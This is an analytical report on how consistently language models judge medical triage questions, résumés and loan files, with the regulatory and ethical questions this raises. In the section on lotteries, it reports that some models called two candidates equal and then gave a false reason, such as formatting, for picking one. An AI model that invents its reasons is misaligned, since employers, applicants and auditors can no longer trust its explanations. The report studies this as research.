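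Average agreement can be high even when some answers are seriously inconsistent. In the respiratory study, ChatGPT's weighted kappa for urgency was 0.86, yet two of its 150 pairs had a major triage inconsistency. One pair was contradictory, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 3.7%. A service with thousands of users would need a more precise estimate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one pair in 1,000 is contradictory, a study would need about 3,000 pairs with no contradictions.

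Model calls for a study of that size would cost little, but physicians would have to read 6,000 answers. A developer could reduce the reading by having the model state an urgency level in a fixed format. Software could then find the disagreements, and physicians would read only those. This would miss answers that agree on urgency but contradict each other on other advice, such as whether to stop a medicine.

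The respiratory and depression studies deliberately included as many emergencies as routine questions, so their averages don't describe ordinary use. Their questions also contained enough information for experts to agree on an answer. A frightened patient may leave out the most important symptom or describe it differently an hour later, and resubmitting identical text can't measure how the advice would change. Retesting after one day or ten days also doesn't show how the advice changes over months of updates. A laboratory that follows the 20-day protocol at least samples several weeks of ordinary operation before trusting a blood test.

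## Hiring: résumé scores, shortlists and rankings

Hiring is closer to psychological testing than medicine or lending is. For about a century, employers have used aptitude tests, structured interviews and work samples to choose between applicants. Personnel psychologists judge these tools by how consistent their scores are and how well they predict job performance. A language model that scores résumés serves the same purpose as an aptitude test, so employers can hold it to the same standards.

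In the usual validation study, an employer scores its applicants, hires some, and months or years later compares the scores with a measure of the hires' work, typically supervisors' ratings. As in lending, the employer has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected.

In the United States, the main professional guidance on such studies is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). SIOP wrote the fifth edition, published in 2018, to agree with the AERA, APA and NCME standards. The Principles cover any procedure an employer uses to make decisions about staff, including interviews and application forms, so they also cover résumé-scoring models. They call for the employer to analyse the job first, and then to collect evidence that the procedure measures what the job requires or predicts how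 well people do it. They also address the reliability of both the selection procedure and the measure of job performance.

### Scores, verdicts and comparisons from the same model

An employer can ask a model for a score, a yes-or-no verdict or a ranking, and the answers don't always agree. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested six ways of asking on 14 Indian jobs, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. Other versions left out one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, for a total of 15 versions per job and 210 in all. Human experts compared pairs that differed by one qualification and agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time.

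Four open-weight models gave each résumé a verdict (shortlist or reject), a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, and a checklist of the qualifications present. They also chose between two résumés presented in both orders, and ranked four résumés presented in all 24 orders. Roy and colleagues made 20 calls per résumé at temperature 0.

The table shows how many of the 14 jobs had a lower average judgment after required qualifications were removed. The first number is for one missing qualification and the second is for three.

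| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade, 1–5 | Score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 / 5 | 9 / 10 | 12 / 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 / 12 | 13 / 14 | 11 / 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 / 2 | 6 / 10 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 / 11 | 11 / 13 | 14 / 14 |

When required qualifications were missing, scores fell more often than verdicts changed. MiniMax's average score for the backend engineer résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but MiniMax still shortlisted the résumé every time.

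The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the 0–100 scale, because any drop counts, however small. If a model ignored the missing qualification and its scores varied randomly, its average would still fall for about 7 of the 14 jobs. A model that answered "shortlist" on all 20 calls would show no change. The drops with three qualifications missing are too consistent to be noise, but drops for 11 of 14 jobs with one missing are weaker evidence.

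Roy and colleagues also looked for the cut score that best reproduced each model's own shortlist. It was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, so an employer that changed models but kept its old cut score could shortlist many more people or far fewer. Even the best cut score matched the model's own verdicts with a balanced accuracy of only 78% for DeepSeek and 80% for GPT-OSS. With those two models, an applicant's result can depend on whether the employer asked for a score or a verdict.

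Asked to choose between two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues infer that the weaker résumé usually won in that order, but some of those results may have been ties, which the models could also declare. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last.

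Twenty calls per résumé are enough to calculate a single-run ICC and a flip rate for every model. Roy and colleagues used the variation between calls to calculate their standard errors, but they published averages and not the variation itself. MiniMax's scores for one résumé did vary at temperature 0, because they averaged 59.5 and twenty identical whole-number scores can't.

### Testing validity when nobody knows the right ranking

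Roy and colleagues took their way of building résumés from Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. An employer can't compare a model's shortlist with the correct one, since nobody knows which applicants would have done best. Castleman and colleagues get round this with pairs of résumés whose order is known by construction. If R(c) is the set of job-relevant qualifications that candidate c has, a valid screener follows two rules:

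if R(a) contains everything in R(b) and something more, choose a

if R(a) = R(b), choose neither

In most real pairs, each applicant has something the other lacks, so the rules don't apply. A screener that breaks the rules is clearly faulty, but it could follow them and still choose poorly between applicants like these.

Castleman and colleagues applied the rules to nine models, using 186 real job descriptions, with résumés written by Claude and Gemini. Newer models have since overtaken all nine. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 99% of pairs. When they differed by only one, it chose the better candidate in 87% of pairs with résumés written by Claude and 93% with those written by Gemini, while GPT-5 did so in 83% and 90%. For most of the models, most errors were refusals to choose, which at least leave the decision to a person. When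 the candidates were equally qualified and differed only in signals of race and gender, most of the models picked one of them in more than 10% of pairs.

On real résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices was about nine percentage points lower on average, but the order of the models stayed roughly the same.

The paper calls the share of correct choices "criterion validity", a term that personnel psychologists normally use for the correlation with job performance. In Kane's scheme, this share is evidence for the scoring step because it shows that the model used the qualifications in its choices. The extrapolation step concerns whether people with those qualifications do the job better.

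An accuracy such as 87% can describe a screener that gets the same 13% of pairs wrong on every run, or one that has a 13% chance of error on every pair. Majority voting across runs would help only the second. Castleman and colleagues' main results don't distinguish between the two.

The difference matters most for rankings. Castleman and colleagues argue that a model with valid pairwise choices can rank a whole pool, because its preferences then form a consistent order that a sorting program can recover. But sorting 100 résumés takes more than 500 comparisons. If 1% of those would change on another run, about five choices in each ranking depend on chance. The number is probably higher in a competitive pool, where neighbouring candidates are nearly equal.

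### Reworded résumés and rival models

Applicants with the same qualifications write very different résumés. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much the writing affects language models' judgments. They invented 102 candidates, six for each of 17 occupations, and wrote five versions of each résumé: in bullet points, with padding, in paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the kind of damage caused by extracting text from a PDF. A program rejected any version that changed the facts. Six small open-weight models then scored the résumés one at a time, and the higher-scoring résumé in each pair counted as the winner.

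Replacing the original bullet points with the new versions changed 28.5% to 45.6% of the pairwise results, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the stronger candidate most often, 78% of the time, but still changed 29.6% of its results. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model that Chen and Xiao examined more closely, the most harmful change was extraction damage, which happens when an employer's software misreads a PDF and which applicants can't control. It changed 47% of results.

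These percentages overstate how often the winner and loser traded places, because they also count changes from a win to a tie. In addition, a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, for whom any order is arbitrary. A more serious problem is that Chen and Xiao report no rerun of the unchanged résumés. If rerunning alone had changed 10% of results, rewording would account for only part of the 29.6%. The models were also very small by current standards, with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

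Chen and Xiao included a keyword-matching program called BM25 for comparison. Only 4% of its results changed, mainly because the rewritten résumés kept the keywords, but it picked the stronger candidate only 49% of the time.

The verdict on a résumé can depend on which model judges it. In *AutoScreen-FW*, Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) had GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3 rate Japanese résumés as high or low quality, using a collection of 1,655 that job-seekers had posted online. The three models did not all agree on 39% of them. With only two possible verdicts, every disagreement was two models against one, so any two models differed on an average of 26% of the résumés (two-thirds of 39%). GPT-5.1 gave the highest average marks for content, structure and language.

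Xu and colleagues used each model's verdicts as an answer key for smaller models. At its best settings for each key, Qwen3-8B matched 87% of GPT-5.1's verdicts, 72% of o3's and 67% of GPT-5.2's. No recruiter judged the résumés, so nobody knows which key was closest to the truth. The study reports no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much of the 26% would have appeared between two runs of the same model.

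### What run noise means for a bias audit

Most audits of hiring models look for discrimination, typically by sending the same résumé under different names and comparing the results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used this method in 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. It used 12 applications each from hiring, lending and medical triage, and 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications at a time.

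An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correcting for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names on the five-point scale, and the shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

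Résumés at the top of the list gained 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049. The data can't establish which effect is really larger. Roy and colleagues found a position effect in the opposite direction, with their models favouring résumés at the end. An employer therefore can't assume a standard correction and has to measure the effect in its own configuration.

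If software shuffles the résumés before each run, the effect of their order adds to the variation between runs. If the list is always alphabetical, the same applicants gain or lose every time, and a retest can't detect the effect.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tried to show that any bias was smaller than a set limit, which is a stronger claim than failing to find bias. For hiring ratings, they put the Black–White difference at no more than 0.084 points, just inside their limit of 0.090. They acknowledge that two of the services added randomness they couldn't control, and that these bounds don't account for variance between runs.

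This omission is less damaging to a comparison of group averages than it may appear. Noise that affects each request independently adds to the scatter of the scores, which the standard errors already reflect. They can't reflect a shift that affects many requests together, such as an update that slightly raises a model's scores for some names. Only a second round of data collection would reveal such a shift. Here, a shift with a standard deviation of just over 0.01 points would be enough to push the bound past 0.090.

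Run noise matters much more when an auditor looks at individual cases. Roy and colleagues put 80 names on each résumé, some with surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and found no significant difference overall. They did find significant differences for Nemotron with names common in the United States. They also highlight pairs of names with large score gaps. For example, GPT-OSS gave an IT résumé missing two required qualifications 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy.

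That gap may be noise, although it looks like discrimination by surname. If a model ignored names completely and its single scores had a standard error of 4 points, as in the lending example, the highest and lowest of 80 scores for the same résumé would still be about 19 points apart on average. DeepSeek scored another pair, Rahul Damor and Rahul Tiwari, at 30 and 70, and noise could explain that gap only if the model were much noisier. Running each of these résumés another 20 times would show whether the name causes the gap.

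A tool can also pass an audit of averages while treating every applicant badly. A model that selected résumés at random would show no average difference between demographic groups, but it would ignore every applicant's qualifications. Employers therefore still need to measure a tool's reliability after it passes a bias audit.

### The Uniform Guidelines and US federal law

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Guidelines explain how American employers can show that a selection procedure is related to the job even though it passes some groups at a much lower rate than others. They ask employers who defend a procedure by its content, such as a typing test for typists, to estimate its reliability whenever feasible.

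The federal government is now abandoning the Uniform Guidelines. According to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates federal hiring, the Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. OPM then removed the Guidelines from its own regulations but kept the requirement that federal hiring procedures be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. The law firm NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, gives 31 July as the effective date and expects little practical impact on private employers.

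Private employers have more reason to watch the EEOC. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says the agency's regulatory plan projected a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing the Guidelines, effective January 2027, but warns that such dates are only aspirations. In October the proposal was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's withdrawal would not bind the other agencies, and the Labor Department's version for federal contractors was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-June.

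Withdrawing the Guidelines would not change the statute behind them, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. If a rejected applicant shows that a particular procedure has a disparate impact on a protected group, the employer would still have to prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. According to National Law Review, the employer would lose the accepted method of proving this, though courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles.

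An employer that screens with a language model may have to defend a model that the provider retired before the case reached court. National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records whatever happens to the Guidelines. For a language model, those records should include the raw output of repeated runs.

### Bias audits in cities and states

State and local rules are moving the other way, and National Law Review counts bias audits of automated hiring tools among the duties that more places now impose. The best-known example is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, which requires an independent audit no more than a year before an employer uses such a tool. (In the EU, the AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk.) The central figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio:

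impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

For tools that return scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. With or without scores, the calculation uses one result per applicant, so an auditor can complete it without running any résumé twice.

For a small group, the ratio of its selection rate to a larger group's can be misleading when it comes from a single run. The Uniform Guidelines' rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. Suppose a tool shortlists 18% of a large group and, on average over many runs, 15 people from a group of 100. The ratio is then 0.83. If the tool is as noisy as the lender's model, the number shortlisted from the smaller group has a standard deviation of about 2 between runs. In about two runs in five, that number would be 14 or fewer, and the ratio would fall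 below 0.80.

The same 100 applicants could therefore produce a warning on one run and none on the next. An employer that could choose which run to submit would seldom have to report a ratio below 0.80. An auditor can prevent this by setting the number of runs in advance and reporting the ratio from each one.

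## Credit: loan decisions and the duty to explain them

Lenders automated credit decisions long before language models existed, mostly with scorecards. A scorecard awards points for facts such as an applicant's debts and payment history, and compares the total with a cut score. The points usually come from logistic regression, which estimates the risk of default from past loans:

risk of default = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)))

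Each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is a weight that the developer estimates from records of people who did and didn't repay. Rescaling the terms turns them into points, with more points for lower risk. The table shows an applicant who scores below the cut score of 70 on an invented scorecard.

| | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
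| Debts relative to income | 14 | 24 | −10 |
| Time in current job | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| Savings | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| Payment history | 30 | 23 | +7 |
| Total | 64 | 71 | −7 |

The scorecard returns 64 for this file every time, so its test-retest reliability is 1. The last column also shows the reasons for the refusal. The applicant lost the most points for debts, followed by a short time in the job.

A language model that reads the same loan file twice may return a score of 64 on one run and 71 on the next. It can write a fluent explanation each time, but its score isn't a sum of fixed points, as a scorecard's is, so the lender has no points table to check the explanation against. A scorecard's weights also come from repayment records, while a general-purpose model comes with no evidence that its scores predict repayment at that lender.

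### How far lenders use language models

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, grades AI agents by how much authority they have. A credit agent might only retrieve an applicant's data. With more authority, it might recommend terms, issue terms a person has approved, or approve, refuse and price loans by itself. A lender can also keep using its scorecard to make the decision and have a language model summarise the file for an underwriter or draft the refusal letter.

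There is little public evidence about lenders' live use of language models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, lists credit decisions among banks' ordinary uses of AI, but that doesn't show how many banks let a language model decide. In mortgages, older automated systems dominated until recently. Han analysed 24.4 million applications from 2019 to 2023 in six large states and found that two systems owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies handled 78% to 90% of the automated evaluations each year. The experiments on language models, including the lending part of Vohra and Ravikiran's bias audit, took place outside any lender's live operation.

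### Exact repetition in financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured how often five models gave identical outputs when rerun on the same task. The models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, with citations; wrote short client messages with a required disclaimer; and turned plain-English questions into database queries. Khatchadourian and Franco ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs in total, and counted outputs as identical only if every character matched. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature 0.

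| Model | Questions about reports | Client messages | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work, including credit decisions, and that larger models are inherently unsuitable. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes the Granite language models.

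The results don't support such a broad conclusion. Sixteen identical outputs are compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 81%. GPT-OSS-120B also differs from the small models in more than size, since it is a mixture of experts and reasons before it answers. Thinking Machines got identical answers from a model about twice as large, so size alone doesn't make a model inconsistent.

The small models' perfect record also didn't hold on every task. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B investigated 50 invented data problems eight times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. It reached the same decision on all eight runs for 47 of the problems.

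The official statements that Khatchadourian and Franco quote are much weaker than their claim that regulators demand proof that repeated runs give identical outputs. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, wanted "consistent and traceable decision-making", and the US derivatives regulator wanted proper documentation. A lender could satisfy both even if two runs produced letters that gave the same decision and reasons in different words. They themselves describe the main US guidance on bank models at the time as calling for independent validation, monitoring and documentation. Its 2026 replacement doesn't call for identical outputs either.

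None of their tasks involved a credit decision. Adding up transactions has one right answer, whereas judging a freelancer's irregular income requires weighing the evidence. A model that adds up transactions consistently may still judge income badly or inconsistently.

Han's experiments include an extreme example of a model that was consistent but showed no judgment. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model assessed 32 real applications for home-equity credit, five times each, at temperature 0. Its records were byte-identical across runs, but it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom a conventional credit model had refused.

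A system that gives the same verdict in every case gets a perfect score on simple agreement. An ICC would reveal the problem, because the variance between cases and the variance within them are both zero, which leaves the ICC undefined. Kappa is also undefined, because the agreement expected by chance is already 100%.

Consistency was also misleading when Han left the temperature unset and divided the work among a chain of agents. With ten agents, 62% of the small model's runs matched the most common verdict for the application. With fifty, 74% did, but the system refused 30 of the 32 applicants. An 8-billion-parameter model with fifty agents reached 83% and referred 30 of the 32 to a person. Models this small are a poor guide to how a leading model would handle a loan file, but any lender could make the same mistake of judging a system by its consistency alone.

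Larger commercial models were very stable in another of Han's tests, which used 32 invented cases from lending, trading and other financial work. Claude Opus 5 gave its usual verdict in 959 of 960 runs. In the other run, it changed a clear loan approval to a referral because of a single late payment, which a human underwriter might also have considered reason enough.

### Recreating a past decision

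A lender may have to defend a refusal months after it has replaced the model. Han therefore measures two properties:

current reproducibility = average share of today's runs that match the case's most common verdict today

historical reproducibility = share of cases whose most common verdict today matches the original one

Current reproducibility is 1 minus the average flip rate, and it can be perfect while historical reproducibility fails. Han shows this with a logistic regression, which has no randomness when it scores an application. The original version used 5,808 past records and the refreshed version used 7,745. Both had the same code and cutoffs: they approved applicants with an estimated risk below 0.45, refused those at 0.55 or above, and referred the rest. Both versions scored the same 1,937 applications, which were outside both sets of records.

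| | Original version | Refreshed version |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with the same result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| AUC | 0.7901 | 0.7899 |
| Estimated risk, case 2270 | 0.5580 | 0.5488 |
| Decision, case 2270 | Refuse | Refer |

An auditor with only the refreshed version would get a referral for case 2270 every time, and so could not reproduce the refusal. The auditor also could not reproduce the original decisions on the 22 other applications whose outcomes changed. All 23 original scores were within about 0.016 of a cutoff, and they moved no more than typical applicants' scores.

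The AUC (another name for the AUROC) does not show these changes, because it depends only on how the model ranks applicants, not on the cutoffs. Accuracy could also barely change. If 12 decisions went from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong, it would rise by one case in 1,937, or 0.05 percentage points.

Language models did not create this problem, since it happened with a conventional model. But a lender that owns a scorecard can solve it by saving a small file with the weights, scaling and cutoffs, while one that rents a language model can save the prompt, the application and the output, but not the model.

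Han also ran the 32 invented cases on four releases of Claude Opus that came out over 185 days. The second release gave the same most common verdict as the first on every case. Agreement with the first then fell to 29 of 32, and the third and fourth releases differed from it on separate cases. Every changed verdict was more cautious, for example "hold" instead of "buy". The added caution may have been an improvement, but a lender that had acted on the first release could no longer recreate those decisions.

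The software around the model also affects the verdicts. At temperature 0, a single Llama agent and a chain of ten agents running the same model each repeated their own most common verdicts perfectly, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. A lender that reorganised its agents would therefore need to retest them, even if it kept the same model.

Han recommends that lenders store everything needed to rerun a decision and that they renew a system's authorisation whenever the model or the agents change. If the provider won't let them keep the model, they can run one themselves or give the system less authority. Running a model themselves helps only if they also keep the same type of hardware, as Suzuki's move to another GPU showed.

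### What US law requires of a credit score

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is the main federal rule on credit decisions. It defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system as one that is based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, built to assess creditworthiness, validated by accepted statistical methods, and periodically revalidated.

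A language model that scores files from a written prompt would probably fail the test, because its scores don't come from such a comparison. A lender could try to meet the conditions by fitting the model's scores to its own repayment records, but it is debatable whether that would be enough.

A system that fails the test is still legal, but Regulation B classes it as "judgmental", along with a loan officer's assessment. The main practical difference is that a qualifying system may use age as a predictive factor, if age doesn't count against applicants 62 or older. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess something relevant to creditworthiness, such as whether income will continue after retirement. A lender whose model receives dates of birth should therefore find out how the model uses them.

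Regulation B sets no minimum test-retest reliability for either kind of system. Retest evidence would fit naturally into a statistical validation, but these provisions do not require a lender that uses a judgmental system to carry out such a validation.

The duty to explain a refusal applies to both. A lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. For scorecards, the lender may use the method in the table at the start of this section, which compares the applicant with people who just passed.

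If a scorecard makes the decision and a language model only drafts the letter, the lender can check each draft against the scorecard's list of reasons. For example, if savings raised an applicant's score relative to people who barely passed, a letter that cites savings as a reason for denial would be wrong.

### One applicant, two reasons for refusal

Suppose the same applicant goes to a lender that uses a language model to decide on loans, again with a cut score of 70. The model gives the file a score of 65, and the stated reason is that the debts are too high for the applicant's income. A clerk submits the file again by mistake, and this time the score is 66 and the stated reason is the applicant's short time in the job. The loan is refused both times, so a study of decision consistency would record perfect agreement even though the reasons differ.

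In Khatchadourian's experiments with agents, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated 50 data problems three times each. It made the same decision all three times on 84% of them but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. The true agreement on decisions may be lower, because the software filled in "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read the agent's answer and didn't record when it had done so. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, therefore checks separately whether a financial agent repeated its verdict, followed the applicable rule and completed the work.

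Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses a loan based on the first run must give the applicant the principal reasons for that decision in its letter. The lender can't substitute a better-sounding reason from the second run, or generate a new explanation a month later that doesn't match what the model considered. But the regulation doesn't prohibit a system from giving a different reason on another run.

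It is less clear whether the model's own explanation satisfies the duty. The file included the debts and the short time in the job on both runs, so both may have lowered the score each time, even though each explanation mentioned only one. An explanation can also sound reasonable without describing what produced the score. The commentary on judgmental systems refers to the factors that the person who made the decision reviewed, which is hard to apply when no person made the decision.

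A lender can test an explanation by changing one fact in the file and rerunning the model. Han did this with the original credit model for case 2270, and each of three changes turned the refusal into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. With a noisy language model, the lender needs repeated runs. Suppose lower debts would raise the applicant's true score from 65 to 71. With a standard error of 4 points, a six-point gain between two single runs could easily be noise. Averaging ten runs on each version of the file reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 5.7 points to 1.8. The test also has to use the model version that made the decision.

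Averaging scores also leaves the lender with reasons that may differ between runs. If the main reason is the applicant's debts in seven of ten runs and the applicant's job in three, Regulation B doesn't specify how to combine them into principal reasons. Giving both may be sensible if tests confirm that both affected the score, since the commentary allows several reasons, though it notes that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

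Which reason the lender gives affects what the applicant does next. On the scorecard, lowering the debts to the level of people who narrowly passed would raise the total to 74, enough for the loan. An applicant who hears only about the job might wait another year and leave the debts as they are.

### Bank supervisors and generative AI

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011, was the main US guidance on bank models until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance asks banks to validate models in proportion to their importance, usually before first use, and to monitor them afterwards. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that doesn't follow it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone.

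A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a scorecard that gives the same answer every time, but not a language model whose answers may vary. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to determine suitable controls for excluded systems through their own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to work out the answers themselves.

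The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-13, withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. It said the agencies would request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have published that request.

Supervisors have started to examine these systems. In June, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks about AI. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

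The OCC's framework for examiners followed in November. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. Examiners are to look more at the consequences of a failure than at how sophisticated the technology is. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, but banks may adapt their validation to a system's non-determinism and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An examiner could therefore ask how often a bank's loan decisions change on a second run, but would have no official limit to compare the answer with.

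Canada and the UK have not excluded generative AI in this way. Guideline E-23 from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model, and is due to take effect in May 2027. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its model-risk principles, SS1/23, to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. The definition of a model in SS1/23 covers qualitative outputs as well as numbers, so it can extend to a written credit assessment. Neither supervisor sets a numerical limit on how much outputs can vary between runs.

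## Should reliability be a condition of deployment?

None of the American, Canadian or British rules described above limits how often a model may change its decision on an identical file. The argument for such a limit goes like this:

1. A consequential judgment should depend only on the case and the stated rules.
2. If an identical case gets a different outcome on a second run, something else decided it.
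3. Above some rate, such changes wrong the people judged or make the judgment useless.
4. Anyone can measure the rate cheaply before deployment.
5. Regulators should therefore require the measurement and set a maximum rate.

Here, an outcome is a decision, or advice that someone will act on. Two refusal letters that differ only in wording count as the same outcome.

### Lotteries and hidden noise

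A fair procedure can deliberately give identical cases different outcomes. Suppose 400 people apply for 100 interview slots, and many of them are about equally good. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that always taking the 100 highest scores is unfair to the people just below the cutoff. The paper relies on the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have claims of different strengths to a scarce good. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49%, a fixed ranking gives the second patient no chance of getting it, although their claims are nearly equal. Broome would hold a weighted lottery, which gives both patients a chance and the one with the stronger claim better odds.

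A lottery among all the applicants could produce absurd results, such as giving a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival instead of one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. The top 50 applicants would get a slot outright, and the next 100 would enter a weighted draw for the remaining 50 slots. In their simulations, a partial lottery reduced the expected quality of the selection by about 2%. When there were more than two employers, the share of people rejected by all of them also fell by over 20%.

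The noise in a lender's model scores resembles a weighted lottery, because stronger loan applications pass more often. A defender of the model could argue that the noise gives applicants who fall just short of the cutoff the chance that fairness requires.

But the odds depend on how much the model's scores for a file vary as well as on how strong the file is. If two applicants both have a true score of 66, four points below the cut, but the standard error is 2 points for one file and 6 for the other, the first applicant passes 2% of the time and the second 25%. If both have a true score of 74, the first passes 98% of the time and the second 75%. Applicants with equally strong files therefore get different chances, which defeats the purpose of a weighted lottery.

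Models don't necessarily choose evenly between equal candidates. When Castleman and colleagues required models to pick one of two equally qualified applicants, the models generally chose White men least often, although the differences were negligible for GPT-5. When models were allowed to abstain, some models' responses described the candidates as equal and then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting.

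Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a deliberate lottery because social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups, and because nobody has matched the randomness to the strength of people's claims. Both objections also apply to noise in a language model. A lender that runs a declared lottery decides who enters, sets the odds, draws once and keeps a record. If the randomness is instead hidden in a model's noise, a loan officer can get another draw by resubmitting the file.

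The premises therefore need a small amendment to allow for rules that include a random draw. A changed outcome is a fault only if the rules didn't call for a draw in that case. For example, a lender can score files as consistently as possible and then draw lots among applicants whose scores are too close to separate.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether near-equal claims call for a lottery. They point out that Broome gives no argument for extending lotteries from equal claims to unequal ones, and suggest that fairness may instead require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. They add that a fixed ranking can come closer to the fair odds than a badly weighted lottery. If the fair odds between two people are 90 to 10, always choosing the first is closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

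Lotteries also make sense only when people compete for something scarce. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant separately. The same reasoning applies to a patient who asks whether their chest pain is an emergency. The right answer doesn't depend on who else is asking, so the argument for lotteries can't justify a random one.

### Whether chance rejections wrong anyone

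A lender could accept all this and still deny that it wrongs anybody by using a noisy model. It must not discriminate or lie to applicants, but it arguably has no general duty to them to pursue its profits efficiently. If it turns away good borrowers at random, it loses their business. On this view, a rejected applicant is unlucky and can try another lender.

This objection is good for one private lender among many, but much weaker where an organisation has other obligations. An employer that advertises its criteria invites people to spend hours on an application, and has some duty to apply those criteria. A hospital owes its patients competent care, so it can't treat a missed emergency as only its own loss.

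The objection also depends on there being another lender that might decide differently. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, two of the critics whom Hedden and Raghavan answer, are more concerned about a single algorithm excluding the same people across a whole sector. Their concern could count against a reliability requirement, because a perfectly consistent model would exclude people more uniformly than a noisy one.

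### One consistent model at many firms

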